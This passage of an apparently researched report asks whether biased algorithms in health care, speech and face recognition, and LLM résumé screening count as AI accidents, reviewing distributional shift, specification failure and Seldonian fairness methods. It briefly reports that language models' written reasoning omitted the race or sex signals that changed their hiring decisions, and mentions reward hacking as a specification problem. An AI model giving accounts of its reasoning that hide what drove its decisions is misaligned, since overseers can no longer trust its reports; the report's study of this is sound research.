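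A feedback loop, which the paper treats as a special case of Goodhart's law, is more plausible. Care management raises some kinds of spending, such as primary care and help at home. Patients in the programme might therefore show higher costs in later data and score higher again, while those left out would continue to show low costs. This is conjecture, not a finding of the study, but a developer who retrained the algorithm every year would have reason to check for it.

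The difficulty of oversight comes closest to explaining how the wrong objective was chosen. In the paper's example, the best test of a cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses something easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A doctor would need to make a similar effort to judge a patient's need properly. Health has many dimensions and no single precise measure, while insurers record costs for every claim. The whole industry substituted cost for need. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This supports the paper's claim that bad objectives often have general causes and aren't just lapses by individual designers.

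The difficulty of measuring illness may explain why the industry started with spending, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked spending against illness by race. Amodei and colleagues propose combining an easily measured proxy with occasional checks against the true objective, to learn when the proxy is reliable. A count of active chronic conditions is also only an approximation of illness, but it is a better one than spending and was not hard to obtain. The maker evidently had the data for it, since it later repeated the study on almost 3.7 million people.

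Amodei and colleagues thought that in the simple systems of their day, developers would often catch faulty objectives in testing or correct them after poor results. They mention advertising software, where a broken feedback loop temporarily reduces revenue. A company notices that loss, but a hospital that gives a programme place to the healthier of two patients gets no comparable signal, because the sicker patient isn't in the programme.

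### Whether the case was an accident

The harm was that sicker patients lost places in the programmes to healthier ones. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who scored high enough, not what later happened to those who didn't, so the medical damage is an inference. The inference is reasonable because health systems and researchers widely regard these programmes as effective and the differences in illness were large. The algorithm allocated scarce help, so withholding it from sicker patients was a harm and not merely a failure to help. By the ordinary standards of discrimination law, an employer that withholds jobs from qualified women has likewise harmed them.

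There is no sign that anyone intended the disparity. The maker left race out of the inputs, confirmed the findings when outsiders presented them, and helped fix the label. This doesn't prove what its staff intended when they chose spending as the label, but a company that wanted the disparity probably would not have behaved this way. Obermeyer and colleagues present the episode as an example of "how biases can indeed arise inadvertently".

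It is less certain whether anyone expected the harm. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so a well-read designer could have predicted the result. But the condition concerns what the designers did expect. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper on what health workers and developers need to know about such tools, suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a cost-based proxy. That seems likely. In six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas found that people rarely work out the formulation of a problem "with explicit normative considerations in mind", so the designers may never have asked how the label would affect different groups.

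The remaining condition is a fault in design, and the obvious candidate is the choice of cost as the label. One wording of the 2016 definition refers only to specifying "the wrong objective function", and an objective can be wrong even if choosing it was reasonable, as Obermeyer and colleagues say it was here. The abstract's phrase, "poor design", is slightly more demanding, but it still seems apt for a tool whose makers had not compared its scores with what the scores were supposed to represent.

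So the case probably meets all four conditions, provided that the purpose of the algorithm was to find people in need.

### If the owner really wanted to predict cost

An insurer or hospital might reply that it wanted a forecast of spending and got a very good one. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, describes the algorithm as predicting costs accurately for Black and white patients alike, "Exactly as we designed it to do". The patients in the sample were under risk-based contracts, in which the health system typically bears some of the loss when care costs more than expected, so it had good reason to care about spending. On this view, the objective was right for the owner and wrong only for the patients, and a definition of accidents based on what the designer wanted would not cover the harm to them.

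The reply fails if we take the algorithm's stated goal at face value. That goal was to predict complex health needs so that health systems could direct help to the patients who had them. However, companies sometimes state better goals than the ones they pursue.

Total spending was a poor objective even for an owner who cared only about money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, so an owner who wants savings should look for patients with high avoidable costs. The predictor trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5 per cent of those costs, against 18.7 per cent for the predictor trained on total costs. It also raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. A good part of the disparity therefore came from a mistake by the owner's own standards.

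However, a wrongly chosen objective explains only part of the disparity. The predictor trained on chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7 per cent Black, but it caught slightly less of the avoidable cost than even the predictor trained on total costs. A hospital that wanted only savings would have correctly and deliberately chosen to predict avoidable costs, and some Black patients would still have lost places that they would have had if patients were selected by illness.

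Predicting total spending can also be the right objective for one use and the wrong one for another. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what everyone will cost, and underpredicting Black patients' bills would only make the budget wrong. If a hospital then uses the same scores to allocate nurses' time, the vendor's objective was still correct, and the fault lies in the hospital's decision to treat a budget forecast as a measure of need.

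Sometimes the objective matches the owner's aim completely. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how much of a discount each applicant would need in order to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000, it can give $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000, and over four years the university takes in an extra $240,000. The practice has shifted support from poorer applicants to equally qualified richer ones. Poverty isn't itself a protected trait, but where it correlates with race, the practice can also produce a racial disparity. A better label would not help, because the university is already predicting what it wants to know. It would have to change its aim, for example to enrolling the most diverse class that could reach a certain graduation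 rate. Some universities may know exactly whom their present aim leaves out.

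## Can unrepresentative data or a new setting produce discrimination?

A system can have the right objective and accurate labels and still discriminate. Its training data may include too few people from one group, or its owner may use it on people unlike those in the training data. Both problems belong to the third source of accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where the objective is right but the system learns badly.

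Unrepresentative data and a new setting often occur together, but only a new setting involves distributional shift in the strict sense, a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. If a minority makes up a tenth of a company's customers and a tenth of the people in its training data, the minority is scarce in the data but nothing has shifted. A developer can usually find problems affecting a scarce group before release by testing each group separately, but finding the effects of a shift requires data from the new setting, which the developer may not have.

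### What an average can hide

Suppose group A makes up 90 per cent of the people in a system's training data and 90 per cent of its users, and group B makes up the rest. The system makes an error for 5 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B. Its average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8 per cent, which may look acceptable to a developer who never sees the error rate for each group.

Training can produce a gap in error rates between groups because the usual objective function averages errors over everyone. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, a change that lowers A's error by one point and raises B's by eight still improves the average, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8. If the model is too simple to fit both groups well, training will favour the larger one.

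Now suppose a customer uses the same system in a town where the groups are equally large. The average error becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20 per cent. This distributional shift makes the system much worse by the developer's usual measure, but the system still serves each group exactly as well as before. The higher average reflects a disparity that already existed.

Amodei and colleagues discuss a standard way of dealing with one kind of shift. Call the input x, the correct answer y, the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution in use p\*. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the answers does not:

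p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)

If this holds, a developer can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x). In the example above, if the input includes a person's group and the members of each group are otherwise alike in both places, each person in group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each person in group B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average error is then 20 per cent, so the developer can predict the error in the town without labelled data from it. Retraining with the same weights would also give the two groups equal total weight.

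Reweighting works poorly when a group is scarce. If group B were one person in a thousand, each of its members would get a weight of 500, and a few unusual people could determine half of the result. A group that is missing from the data can't be reweighted.

The assumption behind the method may also be false, and Amodei and colleagues warn that it can't be tested without labels from the new setting. Differences in dialect can make it false. Some Americans pronounce "pen" like "pin", one of eleven pronunciation features studied in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one speaker in ten does this and the two words are equally common. Then one in eleven of the recordings that sound like "pin" is really "pen". In a city where half the speakers do it, the figure is one in three. Because the same sound now has a different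 probability of being each word, the equation above is false unless the system also has information about the speaker's dialect.

### Accented speech, as an experiment and as a product

Amodei and colleagues used speech recognition as one of their examples. They proposed training a leading speech system on a standard dataset and checking whether it gave well-calibrated results on other kinds of speech, "like noisy and accented speech". A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the words it transcribes with 90 per cent confidence are right. Systems at the time performed poorly on noisy or accented speech when trained only on small datasets, and were usually overconfident about their mistakes.

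The experiment comes close to testing for discrimination, but it measures whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Amodei and colleagues wanted results that were well calibrated "if not necessarily good", so a system that regularly misheard an accent could pass as long as it attached low confidence to those transcriptions. That would help where a person can correct the text, but it would help less when someone's phone asks her to repeat every request. The proposal also treats accents and noise as the same kind of difficulty. They may be the same for an engineer, but noise can affect any caller, while an accent affects the same speakers on every call.

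Four years later, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured the disparity in commercial products. They took recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers from two places in California. They cut the recordings into short clips and matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, which left 2,141 clips from each group. They ran the clips through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and compared the results with transcripts by human experts.

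Their measure was the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted and N the number actually spoken. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the best overall, at 0.27 and 0.15 respectively, and Apple's was the worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest rate of the groups they compared, at 0.41. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23 per cent of the clips of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6 per cent of the clips of white speakers.

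Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. The systems' vocabularies included between 98 and 99 per cent of the words that Black speakers used, and the same was true for white speakers. Publicly available language models, which predict the next word from the previous ones, predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better on average. When Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap was as large as before. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, the parts of the systems that interpret sound.

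Dialect seems to matter more than race itself. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used relatively few features of African American Vernacular English, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 0.38. This difference could partly be chance, since there were so few speakers in each place, but the researchers also found higher error rates in individual clips with more of these features.

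All this fits the explanation that the acoustic models had learned from too little African American speech. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how users experience such errors, attributes the disparities primarily to imbalances in training data. For the five products, this explanation remains an inference, because Koenecke and colleagues could test the acoustic models only from outside. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the speakers in the companies' training data resembled their customers, which would make this purely a case of a scarce group, or differed from them, which would make it a shift as well.

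Work on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole, provides more direct evidence that data can be the problem. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, the large version of the speech model Whisper had a word error rate of 89 per cent on Patois. Madden and colleagues collected about 43 hours of recordings and trained a smaller version further, which brought the rate down to 30 per cent. They also fitted a formula for the error rate:

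WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Here M is the size of the model and D the amount of data. The exponents are nearly equal, so doubling the data lowers the error by about 17 per cent and doubling the model lowers it by about 16. *TRIDENT* presents this as evidence that more data helps more than a larger model, but the difference is small. A better argument for collecting data is that there are only 43 hours of it, so doubling it takes just 43 more.

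Studies since 2020 still find disparities, though few are both recent and large. Scott and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition products in 2022 with four speakers from each of four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest. The speakers read words from a list in a fixed sentence, so differences in grammar or vocabulary couldn't affect the results. The mean word error rate was 20 per cent for African American speakers, 15 for white speakers, 21 for Yakama speakers and 23 for Chicano speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, reports a larger difference from *Decoding disparities* (2024), in which Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues tested an Amazon service on conversations between patients and nurses during home nursing visits. The median word error rate was 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients.

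These percentages don't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the studies used different recordings and tasks. Developers' own tests may not show it either, because a group that is scarce in the test data has little effect on the average, as in the invented example. The datasets behind a widely used public leaderboard for speech recognition are dominated by North American and British English, so *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) offers a separate benchmark for African accents. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had found a similar imbalance in two face datasets, which were dominated by lighter-skinned faces.

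A bad transcript can harm the speaker. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures had a negative psychological effect on the African American users they studied, including a feeling of being "othered". A voice assistant that plays the wrong song probably does little damage each time, but the same failures in a medical record or an emergency call could be serious.

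### Face analysis and the missing women

Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis shows how much an average error rate can depend on who is in the test. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. They built a balanced test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive labels for skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into three lighter and three darker types. The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified.

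| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper describes these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be a different quantity, but the figures only add up if they are shares of each group misclassified.)

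Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of this test set but only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had intended to be geographically diverse. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4 per cent of IJB-A. If IBM's product kept its error rate for each group, its average error on a test set with IJB-A's proportions would be about 5 per cent instead of 12, without any change to the product.

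To check whether poorer photographs from Africa could explain the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were of high and consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there. Every error that Microsoft's product made on those photographs was to classify a darker-skinned woman as a man.

Scarcity is again the likely cause, but the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman that were less common in those data. A shortage of dark faces probably isn't the whole explanation, since Face++ misclassified fewer than one in a hundred darker-skinned men. It may have tended to classify unfamiliar faces as male, which would make its results for darker-skinned men look excellent. Testing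 by skin type alone or by sex alone would have missed part of this pattern.

### A model that is fair in one hospital and unfair in another

The shift in the invented town didn't change how well the system served either group, but some shifts do. Suppose a model for recognising skin conditions is wrong about 10 per cent of rashes and 30 per cent of growths. At the first hospital, nine in ten patients in each age group have rashes and the rest have growths, so the error rate is 12 per cent for young and old alike. At the second, the young patients have the same mix of conditions, but half of the old patients have growths. The error rate is still 12 per cent for the young but 20 per cent for the old. Testing each age group separately at the first hospital would not have revealed this disparity, because it didn't exist there.

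Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found something similar with real records in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The researchers, most of them at Google, used 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses patients from photographs to train a model to recognise skin conditions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service and 12.86 percentage points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

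Schrouff and colleagues then tested which parts of the data had changed and found three differences. The Colombian patients were older. Some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed after the researchers allowed for age, sex and condition. For example, for one type of growth in women over 65, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian, though the Colombian data had only 18 such cases. The researchers call this combination a compound shift. Methods that assume only the inputs have changed, such as reweighting under covariate shift, may fail when this happens.

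Even moving a model between units of one hospital can change how its accuracy differs between groups of patients. In a second experiment, the researchers used records from an American hospital with several intensive care units. They trained a model on 80 per cent of the records of 17,641 patients from the general medical, surgical and trauma units to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. Then they compared its results on held-out patients from those units with its results on patients from the two cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

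Whether fairness carries over depends on the fairness criterion as well as on the shift. If the criterion is an equal rate of positive predictions, the gap between groups is certain to stay the same when the inputs have the same distribution within each group in both places, or

p₀(x|a) = p\*(x|a),

where a is the group. This is a different condition from covariate shift, which concerns the relation between inputs and answers. A hospital could satisfy the covariate shift assumption perfectly and still find that a model selects the sexes at newly unequal rates, because the men it treats are sicker than those at the hospital where the model was trained.

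These experiments used old records, so no patient was harmed. But if a hospital bought such a model after careful testing elsewhere, using it could cause harm that the model's designers had not wanted or expected, even though they had checked for it. The fault would be the failure to test the model in the new hospital. This case fits the 2016 definition better than the speech and face products do, because ordinary testing by group would have revealed the disparities in those products.

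### Language models asked to screen applicants

The hiring tool described at the start of this report had a label, a formula and a threshold. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model needs none of these and can paste in a résumé, describe the company and ask for a yes or no. Because no developer wrote a hiring rule or chose data on past employees, it is much harder to say where any bias came from.

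Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models associated text in African American English with less prestigious jobs than text in standard American English. The models were also more likely to recommend convicting writers of African American English or sentencing them to death. When asked explicitly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive descriptions. Training on human preferences, which companies use partly to reduce racism, widened the gap between these descriptions and the models' bias in response to dialect. A developer who tested only with explicit mentions of race could have thought the problem was nearly solved.

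Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied another way for bias to escape testing. They gave models real résumés and changed only the signs of race or sex, such as the name. The models hardly discriminated in simple tests with a short instruction not to, as earlier researchers had also found. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instruction and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

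The bias returned, and in one open model, Mistral Small, the difference in interview rates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta as the employer. These differences disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest difference in the main results was 12 points. Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

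This is still discrimination in the legal sense, since US employment law protects people of every race and both sexes. It resembles disparate treatment more than disparate impact, because the same résumé got a different answer under a different name, though no person intended that. But the bias runs in the opposite direction from the bias in speech and face recognition, and a shortage of data on white men can hardly explain it. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself caused the bias, but the bias was about as strong when they removed it. Training against bias may have overcorrected in some circumstances, but their experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

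The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decisions on 63 résumés changed when the demographic signal changed, but the reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Removing names wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the models also reacted to membership in an alumni network at a historically Black college.

Changing the model's internal computations worked better. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for inputs about each of two groups and took the difference, after some rescaling, as a direction u associated with race or sex. Then they moved every activation v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

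v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along u, so the formula replaces that amount with b and leaves the rest of v unchanged. This usually reduced the bias to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. They could do this only with open models, whose internals they could alter.

Karvonen and Marks showed a difference between the tests and realistic use. They describe realistic prompts as "out-of-distribution", but the strict definition compares use with the training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, probably including many careers pages, and an outsider doesn't know what examples the companies used to train them against bias. If those examples looked like the simple tests, this would also be distributional shift in the ordinary sense.

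Developers had made race and sex a priority in reducing bias, and the prompts expressly prohibited discrimination, so it is hard to believe that anyone intended these results. They were also unexpected, at least to someone who relied on the existing tests. On those two conditions, the case for calling them accidents is stronger than it is for the medical algorithm that predicted spending, whose designers may never have considered race.

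The other two conditions are harder to meet. The study only simulated hiring, so no applicant lost an interview. A company that used the same models and prompts for real hiring might do harm, but the study can't show that any did. The internal repair shows how the bias operates, but not which decision in design or training produced it. The training against bias probably did not generalise, but that describes the failure without identifying a mistake. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the percentages may not describe current products.

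### Is the fault in the data or in the algorithm?

Researchers have argued bitterly over whether bias in AI systems comes from their data. In June 2020, an image circulated in which a tool for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the system had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that if someone trained exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African.

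In the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that algorithms themselves can be biased too. Part of the dispute is over what "algorithm" means. Calling a piece of mathematics biased sounds absurd, but so does denying that a whole system in use can be biased. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task.

Her simplest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order but hadn't hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two more weeks for their classes to start. The list of names was complete and correct, so better data would not have prevented the delay.

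A machine learning example is k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. It places a centre in each cluster so that the total distance from the points to their centres is as small as possible. Suppose the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. With two centres, the method can put both in the large group. The small group is in the data, but it has too few points to make much difference to the total. Researchers have changed the objective so that each group gets a centre.

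Stinson makes the same point about maximising mean accuracy, a goal that developers often take for granted but that tends to favour the majority. This seems right, and LeCun's own example supports it. If a system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African, then the data determine which group the system gets wrong, but the method resolves doubt in favour of the majority in both countries.

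For a scarce group, however, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the example with errors of 5 and 35 per cent, a developer could collect more data on group B or give its errors more weight in the objective. Copying every example from group B nine times, so that it appears as often as group A, has the same effect on an ordinary sum of errors as multiplying its weight by nine. One repair is to the data and the other is to the algorithm, but the training procedure ends up minimising the same quantity. New data has a further advantage, since it contains information that copies don't, which is why 43 hours of Patois helped so much. (Nine appearances in total are meant here, the original and eight copies.)

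The harm can be an accident in the 2016 sense whether the data or the algorithm caused it, so the dispute over the cause matters more for the remedy than for the classification. A company that believes all bias comes from data will keep collecting more data, even where the problem is a rule like alphabetical order.

### When everyone already knows about the gap

A critic could accept all of this and still object that such disparities have been expected for years. Amodei and colleagues themselves wrote in 2016 that speech systems did badly on accented speech, and the studies of faces and voices were widely reported. Few people will sympathize with a company that releases a speech product in 2026 and then says it was surprised by poor results for Black speakers.

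Stinson separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, and borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. Stinson describes the Toronto case as accidental. She says the same of Street Bump, an app that used drivers' smartphones to find damaged roads and so collected more reports from wealthy neighbourhoods. But she adds that Toronto may fall in a grey area, because it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the delay.

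The 2016 condition concerns what the designers actually expected, so a negligent developer who never read the literature and never tested by group can still meet it. A developer who read the literature, believed it and released the product without checking probably can't. An awkward consequence is that ignorance makes a harm more likely to qualify as an accident.

A developer can also know that gaps are common without knowing about a particular one. In Scott and colleagues' small test, IBM's system had an error rate of 21 per cent for both African American and white speakers, but 35 per cent for Chicano speakers. A developer who had checked only for the well-known disparity between African American and white speakers would have found nothing wrong. In the intensive care experiment, knowing that fairness often fails to carry over between units would have given no reason to predict that patients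 aged 45 to 64 would go from doing worse than others to doing better. The objection is strong against a speech company that overlooks African American English in 2026, but much weaker against a hospital that moves a tested model to another ward.

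## Is bias a failure to specify what the designer wanted?

Several AI safety researchers have put biased software in the same category as a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. In both cases, the designers cared about something that they left out of the instructions. Written out in full, the argument for treating the two alike goes like this:

1. The designers want a system that does its job and treats people fairly.
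2. They give it an objective that covers the job and leaves fairness out.
3. Training produces whatever scores best on that objective, whether or not it is fair.
4. The resulting discrimination is therefore a specification failure, meaning a mismatch between what the designers wanted and the objective or rule that they gave the system.

If this is right, a lot of discrimination falls within the 2016 definition of an accident. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists a wrong objective as one source of accidents, and designers who leave something out by mistake don't intend the harm that follows. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness fits the argument well. Other cases fit it less well, and in some of them even the first premise is doubtful.

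### How fairness came to be listed under specification

The argument grew out of a classification of safety problems by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented simple test environments for learning agents, each with a reward that the agent could observe and a performance measure that it couldn't. If the two differed, it was a specification problem, because the agent was learning to pursue the wrong goal. If they matched and the agent still did badly, for example because its surroundings had changed, it was a robustness problem. The environments covered side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and several other problems, but not fairness.

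In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The organisers of a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) adopted this division. Their announcement, *Safe Machine Learning*, describes specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. It lists fairness under specification, alongside reward hacking and side effects. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had treated reward hacking and side effects as accident problems and fairness as a related topic.

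Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Few fairness researchers seem to have come. Of the 35 accepted papers, two were about fairness and 14 were about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system). One panel warned that near-term and long-term problems are often similar but that their solutions may not transfer, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring much from a shared heading.

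*Safe Machine Learning*, a tutorial at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), came closest to stating the argument. According to its abstract, specification research deals with undesired behaviour caused by "objectives that are only surrogates of desired ones", and the first example is training on data that contain historical biases. In the tutorial's slides, Chiappa and Leike (2019) sort dangers into faults and misuse. Fairness, biased datasets, alignment and reward hacking are among the faults, while deep fakes and terrorism are misuse. The slide also separates short-term from long-term dangers, apparently placing fairness in the first group and alignment in the second. On this view, fairness and alignment differ mainly in when they become urgent.

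The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought the same scheme to policymakers in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021). Arnold and Toner list "unexpected racial and gender discrimination by machine learning software" among the AI accidents that were already making headlines. They count it as misuse when authoritarian governments use AI to discriminate on purpose. For them, intention decides whether discrimination is an accident, much as it does in the 2016 definition.

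### Amazon's hiring tool and the designer's ideal

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a companion paper, explains specification failure by distinguishing three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug quickly without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is how the system behaves in use. The aim is for the revealed specification to match the ideal one.

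Rudner and Toner's example of discrimination is Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants from one to five stars, which Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The ideal was to give high ratings to strong candidates, but the design gave high ratings to candidates who resembled past hires. The revealed behaviour, which Amazon's engineers discovered after several months, included lower ratings for résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner point out that it's unclear how much the company used the tool. An accident requires harm, so the case is a better example of a specification failure than of an accident.

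Discrimination that comes from unrepresentative data is harder to classify. Arnold and Toner imagine a smartphone app for detecting skin cancer, which its developers trained and tested mainly on people in northern Europe. The app misses cancers on darker skin, and hundreds of Black users die. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure caused by distributional shift, whereas the ICLR organisers mention sampling bias under fairness, which they list under specification. Arnold and Toner's classification seems better, because the app's objective may have been right. The same may be true of much of the speech recognition and face analysis software that works badly for some groups. The specification argument therefore covers at most one of several kinds of discrimination.

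The first premise is also hard to check, because nobody can observe an ideal specification directly. Outsiders have to infer what the designers wanted, and they tend to be generous. For example, when Rudner and Toner discuss social media companies whose software promotes extremist content, they write that the ideal "would presumably be" to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. They may be right, but if observers can credit designers with every decent aim, any harm becomes a specification failure, including harm that the designers knew about and didn't mind.

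Rudner and Toner say that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or "simply indifferent to potential harms". Indifference is the important case for discrimination. An employer who would be equally happy with a fair or an unfair hiring tool has no wish that the objective fails to express, so the first premise is false of that employer, even though the tool might be identical to Amazon's. Without internal documents or testimony, it may be impossible to tell whether a company forgot about fairness or didn't care.

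### A method for stating what a system must not do

The best technical support for the specification argument comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). They developed one method for preventing both sexist predictions and dangerous doses of insulin. They call algorithms of this type Seldonian.

With a standard learning algorithm, someone who cares about fairness must either add a penalty for unfairness to the objective or exclude unfair solutions from the search. Both are difficult, because the penalty has to be weighted correctly against the rest of the objective, and excluding unfair solutions requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

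A Seldonian algorithm lets the user state a limit and a permitted probability of breaking it. It must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the solution that it returns, g measures the undesirable behaviour in such a way that anything above zero is unacceptable, and δ is the permitted failure probability. If the user wants a hiring tool's average error for men to be within 0.05 points of its average error for women, g is the size of the difference minus 0.05. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may break that limit on at most 5 per cent of the datasets that it could have received. This does not mean that 95 per cent of women will get a fair score, since the limit is on an average.

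The algorithm first divides its data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that does well on the main objective and seems likely to pass a safety test, then runs the test on the other part. The test uses standard statistics to calculate an upper bound on how large the undesirable behaviour could plausibly be, given the amount of data. If the measured difference between men and women is 0.02 and the upper bound is 0.04, the candidate passes. If the measured difference is 0.04 but the upper bound is 0.07, it fails, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

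Returning no solution is especially useful when the data include few members of a group. If the held-out data include few women, the bound will be wide, and the algorithm will usually return no solution. A standard algorithm would return one however little evidence there was about women.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their average grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, the researchers' website at the University of Massachusetts. Squared error, a common objective in such tasks, doesn't compare errors between the sexes. If half the students were men, predictions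 that were 0.15 points too high for men and 0.15 points too low for women would be right on average.

The researchers then set a limit of 0.05 points on the difference, with δ = 0.05. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm stayed within this limit and always returned a solution. Both versions rely on statistical approximations, so their 95 per cent guarantee is also approximate. The user didn't have to know what had caused the bias. This is a considerable advantage because, as the researchers explain on the UMass site, there are many possible causes and it would be unreasonable to expect a user to identify the right one.

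In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues had algorithms predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, applying five different fairness criteria one at a time. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, and they did so with little loss of accuracy. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two leading methods designed for fairness, each violated at least one.

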